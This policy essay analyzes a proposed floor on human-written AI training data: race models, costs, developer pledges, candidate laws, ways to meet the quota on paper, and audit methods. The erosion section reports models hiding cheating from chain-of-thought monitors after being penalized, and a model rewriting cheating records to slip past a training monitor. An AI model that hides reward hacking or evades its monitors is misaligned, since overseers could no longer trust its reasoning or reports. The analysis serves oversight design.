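The fear of a disaster that would hit winners and losers alike may not slow a race down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive work. In a simplified version of his argument, the winner's prize is V, the loser gets S, and whoever deploys brings a probability p of a disaster that costs each player D. The gain from being first is:

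(V − pD) − (S − pD) = V − S

The disaster cancels out, so making it worse doesn't make waiting more attractive. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as D grows. He also argues that smaller disasters along the way would not deter the players, because the prize for winning would be unchanged.

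Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model is close to the middle case in the table above. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and expect their opponent to continue.

The cancellation applies to the decision to race. A developer deciding whether to meet a human-share floor intends to race either way, and is choosing how to train its model. Suppose its rival ignores the floor. Complying then pays if:

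chance of winning under the floor × cut in disaster risk × D > lost chance of winning × (V − S)

If a floor on human data lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent, it has to reduce the risk from the developer's own model enough to make up for that loss. When a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, the reduction has to be at least 1.1 percentage points. When the ratio is a hundred to one, 0.11 points is enough. The severity of a disaster matters to this choice only if the developer is convinced that human data reduces the risk.

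Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make developers liable for unsafe deployment, which eliminates the suicide region in his model when the liability reaches 2D, the total loss to both players. The other is for the winner to share its prize, for example through a clause committing it to distribute windfall profits. In the example above, halving the gap between winning and losing would halve the amount by which the floor needs to reduce risk. Liability is harder to apply because no company could pay for a global disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce the penalty after an existential disaster, but argues the threat would still deter developers beforehand.

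In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restraint depends on the size of the leader's lead. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety reduces the team's progress by one unit. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between them.

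When two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by L, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − L. It prefers to let the leader win if s − L is no more than s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford:

s = L / e

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 under full enmity, or 0.4 if enmity falls to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that danger rises when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. On this view, a company would accept a human share unilaterally only if its lead could cover the lost capability.

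### Does safety always cost capability?

Being safer does not always make a developer slower, although these race models assume it does. Canale's survey of alignment taxes included a case in which training on human preferences improved larger models, and Damani and colleagues made a model's work more like a person's while keeping nearly all of its accuracy.

The market can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition on safety can become a "Race to the Top". He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure also discourages caution. His evidence is anecdotal and his company benefits from the argument, but he has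 seen the hiring market firsthand.

Investors, at least, did not react badly when Anthropic announced new limits on itself in November. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the limits to cost little.

A binding floor reduces capability by definition, at least in the short run, so any reward for meeting it has to come from customers, employees, investors or regulators. Such a reward works only if outsiders can tell who complied. In the two-developer game, a reward worth 2 to each developer that complies lowers the first boundary from 6.7 to 4.

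### Who would pay

The game gives both developers the same costs, but a real floor would not. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest), Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue that established companies have an advantage that money may not overcome. They compare text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it has no radioactive contamination. Companies that ran email, messaging, spell-checking or storage services before 2022 are best placed, because they may hold large private collections of human writing.

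Established companies also get human judgments almost free. Burden and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot can ask millions of users which of two answers they prefer. A newcomer needs such users to build a product good enough to attract them. If a rule let developers meet their reinforcement learning quota with these judgments, a company with a large user base could comply at very little cost, while a newcomer would have to pay people to provide them.

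In pretraining, the disadvantage looks smaller than Burden and colleagues suggest. They warn that people can easily change the date on a web page, but public archives such as Common Crawl record when they collected each page and hold many collections from before 2022. A university team built K2-Horizon with enough human text to meet a 30 percent floor. Newcomers would have more trouble if the floor were higher or if copyright holders withdrew material that older companies had already used.

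Developers that depend on distillation would lose more. Enough new human writing to meet a 30 percent floor in K2-Horizon's fine-tuning would cost about $7.4 billion by the earlier estimate. Few developers outside the largest companies could pay that. If ten developers shared one collection, each would pay about $740 million, so a rule that allowed shared data would be much less expensive for small developers.

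The burden is distributed differently when measured in time. By the earlier estimates, a 30 percent floor at every stage would delay a developer like the K2 team by about 16 days and one that spends half its computing power on reinforcement learning by up to 52. If both complied, the second developer would still lose up to about 36 days relative to the first. It might therefore reject the rule even if it were certain that everyone else would comply. The companies with the strongest models are probably among those that use the most reinforcement learning.

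Governments could reduce the imbalance by widening access to human data, but existing law is slow. In the European Union, a newcomer that wanted a dominant company's archive would have to prove that the company was dominant in the relevant market, that its refusal was abusive and that nothing justified it. The company could cite copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy in response. Germany added a provision for data access in 2021, but Burden and colleagues find that it has not yet proved effective, perhaps because start-ups don't plan their businesses around long lawsuits with the largest technology companies. They propose that a trusted body hold uncontaminated datasets, charge developers for access and pass some of the fees to the main contributors.

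### Market concentration and the common pool

Market concentration may give companies a reason to protect human data as well as the power to hoard it. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economic study, models businesses that choose between human labor and AI. Both kinds of work produce data that later AI learns from. People contribute more new information because they rely on their own observations, while AI mostly repeats patterns in the historical record.

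With many small competitors, each business ignores its effect on the common pool of data, so businesses use too much AI and the best policy is to tax it. A single AI supplier that looks ahead takes the damage to the pool into account, because it will have to train on that data later. But it also sets its price above the efficient level, so AI is used too little and the best policy is a subsidy. In a simplified example of why concentration matters, five equal companies share a pool, and one that does 100 units of damage bears only 20 of them, while a monopolist would bear all 100.

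The study's exact numbers deserve caution. Its estimate that AI-generated data has only 8 percent of the quality of human data is based on experiments from 2023 and 2024 that trained models repeatedly on their own output. The pretraining experiments that mixed human text with rephrased text gave much better results, as did mathematics and code with automatic checks. The study also considers a case like AlphaGo Zero, where AI produces the better data and using more AI improves the data pool.

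Damage to the common pool also differs from the harm a floor is meant to prevent. A developer whose model gets worse for lack of human text suffers most of the loss itself, so it has good reason to act without a rule. Drift in values is more likely to need a rule because it may harm people who neither built nor bought the model. A monopolist would have no special reason to prevent that harm unless it lost customers or faced liability.

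### What developers have done so far

Employees at the leading companies describe a situation much like the one in the race models. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 of them wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

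Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. It noted that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. An agreement among competitors on how to train their products could be one of these kinds. Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed slowing down.

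In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is close to the 52-day upper estimate for a 30 percent floor. But other research continued during the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

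Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, as 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. The delays are limited because research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

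Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate, but the promise is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. A company with a lead of a few months volunteered to wait two weeks and asked the government to impose a longer wait on everyone.

OpenAI's proposal relies on a common limit instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) considers limits that keep moving to be no limits.

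OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such openness makes a race more dangerous, because a follower that knows the gap is small has more reason to cut corners. But common limits are hard to agree on without openness.

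Anthropic responded within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to using the measure as a limit. The measure does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would push developers to do more of their training there. A human share that applied only to pretraining tokens would have the same weakness.

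Developers would also disagree about whether rephrased text counts as human data, because counting it would help some of them far more than others. In negotiations over a 50 percent floor, the K2 team would need rephrased text to count, while Poolside could insist on excluding it without losing anything.

Promises that no rule enforces have often weakened under pressure. The closest precedent for a reserved share is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt training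 if its safeguards fell behind, partly because stopping alone would do little good while its rivals continued.

Companies can also weaken a rule before it is adopted. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Six weeks later, Amodei called for tougher legislation. His five principles cover risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, the waiting period and the pace of progress, but not the origin of training data.

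### Laws that could carry a floor

None of the laws or bills examined here requires a human share, but several could include one. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data quality rules for high-risk systems, and the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Regulators could recommend a human share as one way to reduce those risks, though they would need better evidence that it works. Burden and colleagues consider Article 10 insufficient for protecting human data because it places duties on AI developers but not on the companies that hold the data.

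*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A human-data requirement would fit most naturally in the MONITOR Act, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator could make a minimum share of human data a condition of approval. To enforce the requirement through the power to block dangerous models, the government would have to argue that too little human data makes a model dangerous, which nobody has shown.

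The FRONTIER Act is a less direct route. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the July version's duties as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. A developer could include a human share in its risk-management framework but would not have to. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could also try a floor first.

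Developers outside a rule's reach could ignore it, but they might meet a low enough floor anyway. K2-Horizon, from Abu Dhabi, would already meet a 30 percent floor on pretraining tokens. A higher floor, or one that covered reinforcement learning, would give outside developers an advantage. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Under a floor with the same scope, a foreign company would have to comply, train a separate version or leave the market. A law that applied only to training within a country's borders would be easier to avoid, since a company could move the training abroad or fine-tune a foreign model.

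Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A 30 percent floor would use up 4 to 28 percent of that lead, and a 50 percent floor 25 to 70 percent. The United States could therefore impose the lower floor without an agreement with China and probably remain ahead. But Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, so the delays from all precautions taken without China would have to fit within the same few months. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would cause about as much delay as the slower version of a 30 percent floor.

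## Could a developer erode the rule unnoticed?

A developer could meet a required human share on paper without serving most of its purpose, and outsiders would probably not notice. Most ways of doing this involve no false statement, and current disclosure laws don't require the figures that would expose them. An inspector with full access to the training logs could catch many of them. The hardest to catch is AI-written text that paid workers submit as their own, because the developer may not know about it either.

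### Meeting the quota on paper

The simplest method is to count text rewritten by a model as human. That would raise Trinity Large's human share from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent with no change to its training. A model trained on rewritten text still learns most of the facts people recorded, but it learns them in another model's wording and may pick up some of that model's traits. An inspector could check for this by comparing a sample of the training documents with archived copies of the original pages.

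Records of chip use would also help. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, while generating text takes about two. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, according to Sirovatka and colleagues, so its 17 trillion training tokens required about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Generating 8 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about a tenth as many, which is hard to hide from someone who can see how the chips were used. But a developer's chip records would not show rewritten text that it bought or downloaded.

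A developer could fill the quota with human text that has little influence on the model, such as product listings, legal boilerplate and sports results. This filler is cheap to collect and less likely to interfere with what the synthetic data teaches, though it saves no computing power because the model still has to train on it. The model would gain little of the breadth of human attitudes that the quota is meant to preserve. An inspector could spot the filler by reading a random sample, but would have no grounds to object if the quota is measured in tokens.

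The timing of human data matters too. Developers often change the data mix during a training run, and Sirovatka and colleagues mark these changes on a chart of Trinity Large's training error. A developer could put all its human text in the first 40 percent of training. Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training.

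A developer can also reduce the effect of human tokens by giving them a lower weight in the training objective. If human tokens have weight w and synthetic tokens have weight 1, then:

effective human share = h × w / (h × w + 1 − h)

With h at 40 percent and w at 0.1, the effective share is about 6 percent. The inspector could not determine the timing or the weights from total token counts, and would need the order of the data and the training code.

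Finally, a developer can move training into stages that the rule doesn't count. If the rule covers only pretraining, the developer can do more reinforcement learning. It can also train a teacher model with no human data, never release it, and distill it into a student that meets the quota. In both cases, the released model learns much of its behavior outside the counted data. An inspector could compare the chip time the developer reported with the time its chips were running, but those records would not include a teacher that belongs to another company.

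### A run that reports 40 percent

In an invented example with proportions similar to those of large open models, a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens and reports that 40 percent of them are human.

| Stage | Total tokens | Human tokens | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 17 trillion | 7.8 trillion | 46% |
| Mid-training | 2 trillion | 0.16 trillion | 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.4 trillion | 0.04 trillion | 10% |
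| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 trillion | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 20 trillion | 8 trillion | 40% |

The reported 40 percent is correct. But if every post-training update uses the same number of tokens, human data accounts for only 4 percent of those updates, all in supervised fine-tuning. The developer could remove those 0.04 trillion human tokens and still report 40 percent after rounding.

The result also depends on how the developer counts rewritten text. If a third of the human text in pretraining is really rephrased text, strictly human tokens fall to 5.4 trillion, or 27 percent of the total. The developer would then miss a 30 percent floor that it appeared to exceed comfortably. An inspector who saw only the bottom row would miss both the rephrasing and the lack of human data in post-training. The full table would reveal the lack of human data in post-training but not the rephrasing.

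### Human data from workers who use AI

A rule that required human demonstrations or judgments would lead developers to hire contractors, and many people who do paid online tasks use AI to complete them. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers on one summarization task had used a language model, though they studied only 44 workers. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy text roughly halved the rate. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the participants they surveyed on a research platform had used AI to help answer open-ended questions.

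These people were crowd workers and survey participants, and the experts who write demonstrations for AI companies may behave differently. The experts earn more and may face closer checks, but their tasks take longer, so they have more to gain from a shortcut. If models wrote a third of the text a developer bought as human writing, a nominal 30 percent human share would be 20 percent. To reach a true 30 percent, the developer would have to buy enough text for a nominal 45 percent.

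The model would then be distilled from whatever chatbots the workers used, which the developer did not choose and can't name. The inspector would see contracts, invoices and the names of real people.

Judgments are even harder to check, because choosing the better of two answers leaves no text to examine. Speed and attention checks no longer help much. In 2025, Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks in his tests.

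One possible check is to plant questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a known way. Suppose unaided people choose the chatbots' wrong answer 20 percent of the time, while the contractor's workers choose it 44 percent of the time. If workers who use AI always copy its answer, the share of answers that come from AI is:

(0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 30 percent

The check works only while the planted questions stay secret and the chatbots keep making the same mistakes.

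### Drift without intent

Some of this erosion could happen unintentionally. The K2 team's web text included Nemotron datasets that were largely model-written, and a less careful developer might count all of it as human because it was labeled as web data. Changing the training objective can also reduce the human share. Ng and Dodgson's best objective gives less weight to tokens that the model assigns low probability, which are more common in human text. The prediction errors that Chandra and colleagues measured on mathematical solutions correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42 percent for human text and 57 percent for model text. Weighting tokens by those probabilities would reduce a 30 percent human share to about 24 percent.

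If a developer evades the rule deliberately, someone at the company knows the true share of human data, so internal messages or a whistleblower may reveal it. Drift may leave no such evidence, because the company keeps honest records but nobody has combined them to calculate the share.

Recent accidents with a different training rule show how easily this can happen. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Penalizing the model for what it writes could teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping, so some developers prohibit such penalties. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

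The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring system, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

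If cheating rose in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An inspector who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating was falling. The accident did little harm because the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But a human-share report could mislead in the same way if the reported share stayed acceptable while the model's behavior changed.

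A similar accident affected released models. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic is unsure how much it changed the final model's reasoning. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

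Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent accident at the company. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It does not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's safety case did not rely heavily on the reasoning.

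Redwood argues that looking at 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If a fault affects 8 percent of samples, the chance of missing it in 100 samples is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If a fault affects 0.01 percent, 100 samples have only a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 samples. A small random check would therefore be enough to find a large shortfall in the human share, but it could easily miss a small one in an influential part of training, which is why Redwood suggests concentrating some checks there.

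### What disclosure laws reveal

The public summaries that the European Union requires would not expose any of these methods. The European Commission's template has a heading for synthetic data that the provider generated or commissioned. AI text that a developer collected from the web or unknowingly bought from workers would appear under other headings, as web pages or licensed data. Providers also list the domains that supplied the most scraped text, which could help an inspector spot a corpus full of filler, but the list does not show how much text was used at each stage of training.

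The Commission can find out more in private. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the origin of their data, how they selected it and how many data points it contains, and to provide it on request. An official could ask for a table like the one above, but the Act doesn't require developers to calculate a human share, so they might not have the figures.

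California's AB 2013, which created the disclosure duty in the state's Civil Code, took effect in January 2026. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. They may explain why they needed synthetic data but don't have to say how much they used. The law sets no penalty of its own.

Voluntary disclosures are similarly vague. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists instruction data, human preferences, tool-use data and a "curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" among the model's post-training data. It does not give amounts or specify whether people or models wrote the solutions. Sirovatka and colleagues report that business customers frequently need clarity about where a model's data came from, so these customers may be able to get more detail.

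### Checking what the model trained on

To verify a disclosure, an inspector would need evidence that the developer trained on the data it listed. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method called proof of training data. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the order of the data. It gives the inspector cryptographic hashes of these records, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone later altered the files. The inspector then chooses parts of the training run, repeats them from the saved copies and checks that the results match.

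The inspector can also test whether the saved models were trained on the listed data. A model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it than similar text it has not trained on. If the model shows no such advantage on the human documents that the developer lists for that stretch of training, it probably didn't train on them. This method works well against a developer who claims human data that it never used. The records would show when the model trained on each document and with what weight.

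If a developer falsified 5 percent of the stretches, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have a 64 percent chance of catching it, and checking 60 would raise that to 95 percent. The inspector must choose which stretches to check after receiving the hashes, or the developer could falsify only those that won't be checked.

Small amounts of unlisted data are harder to find than missing data, because they barely change the result. Choi and colleagues tested their method on language models far smaller than today's. Repeating a stretch of training on different chips also doesn't give exactly the same numbers. Developers would have to let the inspector see valuable data and code, perhaps only inside a secure facility. Even a perfect proof that the model trained on a document wouldn't show who wrote it.

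### Checking who wrote the text

AI-text detectors have improved, but mixed authorship remains difficult. In a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago, the best commercial detector rarely mistook human text for AI text or the reverse on longer passages, while an open-source detector did far worse. The audit used passages that were wholly human or wholly generated, whereas a training corpus also contains edited drafts, translations and code. The audit also predates the models of 2026. Burden and colleagues consider current methods for finding and removing AI text not very effective.

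An inspector has an easier task than a teacher who suspects one student, because the inspector needs only the overall share. If the detector's error rates are known, they can be corrected for:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text. If it flags 20 percent of the documents in a human quota, the estimated AI share is (20 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 20 percent. With 10,000 sampled documents, the margin of error from sampling is only about 1 point. But if light editing has cut the catch rate to 50 percent without the inspector's knowledge, the true share is about 38 percent, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

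A developer could also keep editing its text until a detector accepted it. Anthropic's tests of its own training monitor give some idea of how well that might work, although the monitor looks for cheating, not AI authorship. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating to make them harder for the monitor to catch. When the model had one attempt at each record, the monitor still treated all of them as severe problems. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40 percent of the records avoided that classification. An inspector would therefore do better to keep its detector private so that the developer can't test text against it.

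Watermarks offer stronger evidence when they are present. A common type secretly divides the possible next tokens into two halves and nudges the model toward one of them. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favored half, and the chance of finding 140 is less than one in 10 million. Paraphrasing weakens the signal. In 2024, Sander and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text can leave detectable traces in it, even when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. An inspector might be able to test a finished model this way without seeing its data.

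Checking for watermarks would mainly catch accidents, such as workers pasting in answers from a watermarked chatbot. A developer that generates its own synthetic text can turn the watermark off, and so can anyone running an open model. Burden and colleagues regard the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content as a step in the right direction, but its effect on training data is still unknown.

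Provenance records document human text when someone creates or collects it. Archives' capture dates already do this for old text, but new text is harder to document. A digital signature can prove who submitted a document but not who composed it, and a worker can retype a chatbot's answer while software records every keystroke. Supervised writing sessions without access to AI would be more reliable, but they would raise the price of text that is already expensive.

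### When a fine is enough

A developer that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine exceeds what it would gain by cheating:

probability of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

The EU's AI Act caps most fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If such a company values each month of lead over its rivals at $0.5 billion and the rule would delay it by one month, the largest possible fine deters a violation only if the probability of detection exceeds one in three. If the rule would delay it by three months, the gain from a violation equals that fine, so even certain detection would only make the company indifferent between complying and not.

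The table applies the same assumptions to the earlier upper estimates of delay.

| Floor at every stage | Delay | Gain from cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, mostly pretraining | 16 days | $0.26 billion | 18% |
| 30%, half reinforcement learning | 52 days | $0.86 billion | 57% |
| 50%, mostly pretraining | 3.0 months | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| 50%, half reinforcement learning | 4.2 months | $2.1 billion | No probability is enough |

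These gains leave out the cost of human writing, which can be much larger. The earlier estimate of $7.4 billion for human demonstrations in K2-Horizon's fine-tuning is nearly five times the maximum fine, which would make the rule very hard to enforce. If the share is counted in examples instead of tokens, the cost falls to $74 million, which would raise the necessary detection probability by only 5 percentage points.

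False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a 10 percent chance of being fined by mistake, complying reduces the expected fine by less, so the detection probability needed for a one-month delay rises from 33 to 43 percent. A detector that often mistakes human text for AI text would be unfair and would make cheating more attractive.

Regulators could also penalize the company by keeping its model off the market. A three-month ban would cost it another $1.5 billion on the same assumptions, so the detection probability needed for a one-month delay would fall to one in six. Fines do less to prevent drift, because a company can't weigh the gain from a mistake it doesn't know about, but they can still encourage it to look for mistakes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most of Anthropic's faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build,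 which would cost far less than any fine in the table.

### Rules that are harder to erode

A better rule would count human data in a way that makes it hard for developers to comply without serving the rule's purpose. None of the main options prevents this entirely.

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A separate minimum for each stage | Moving training to stages that don't count | Redrawing the boundaries between stages |
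| Counting tokens by their weight in training | Giving human text little influence | Using filler at full weight |
| Counting only text from a registered archive | Counting rewritten or newly generated text | Choosing the least useful text in the archive |
| Human judgments made under supervision | Undisclosed AI use by workers | Asking people trivial questions |
| Secret tests of the finished model | Meeting the quota without the intended effect | Learning the test's contents over time |

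For pretraining, a registered archive looks most practical. The trusted body that Burden and colleagues propose could hold text collected before late 2022 and publish a hash of each document. Only exact matches would count toward the quota, so rewritten text would fail automatically and inspectors would not need an AI-text detector. For sensitive collections, Burden and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which the developer trains on the data where it is held. The holder would then have its own record of how much training used the data, which the developer could not easily alter. But an archive of old web pages would do little for post-training.

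For reinforcement learning, a rule that counted human-set tasks or human judgments would be relatively easy to audit. A developer could register the tasks before training starts, and people could make many of the judgments under supervision.

An inspector could directly test how much the human data influences the model by repeating a short stretch of training with synthetic documents in place of the human ones. This adapts Redwood's suggestion for finding faulty scoring code, which is to change the model's reasoning and see whether its score changes. If the two models behaved almost identically, the human data would have had little effect in that stretch. But a short stretch might produce a difference too small to measure, and a large difference would not prove that the human data had improved the model's values.

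Secret tests come closest to serving the rule's purpose, because they measure the model's behavior instead of its training data. The people who train the model must not see them. Anthropic tries to maintain this separation internally by never training directly on its audits and deployment monitoring, and by testing a fix on different data from the data used to make it. A regulator could hold its own tests and replace some after every use. But if a test could measure human values reliably, a regulator could require developers to pass it and let them choose their own mix of data.
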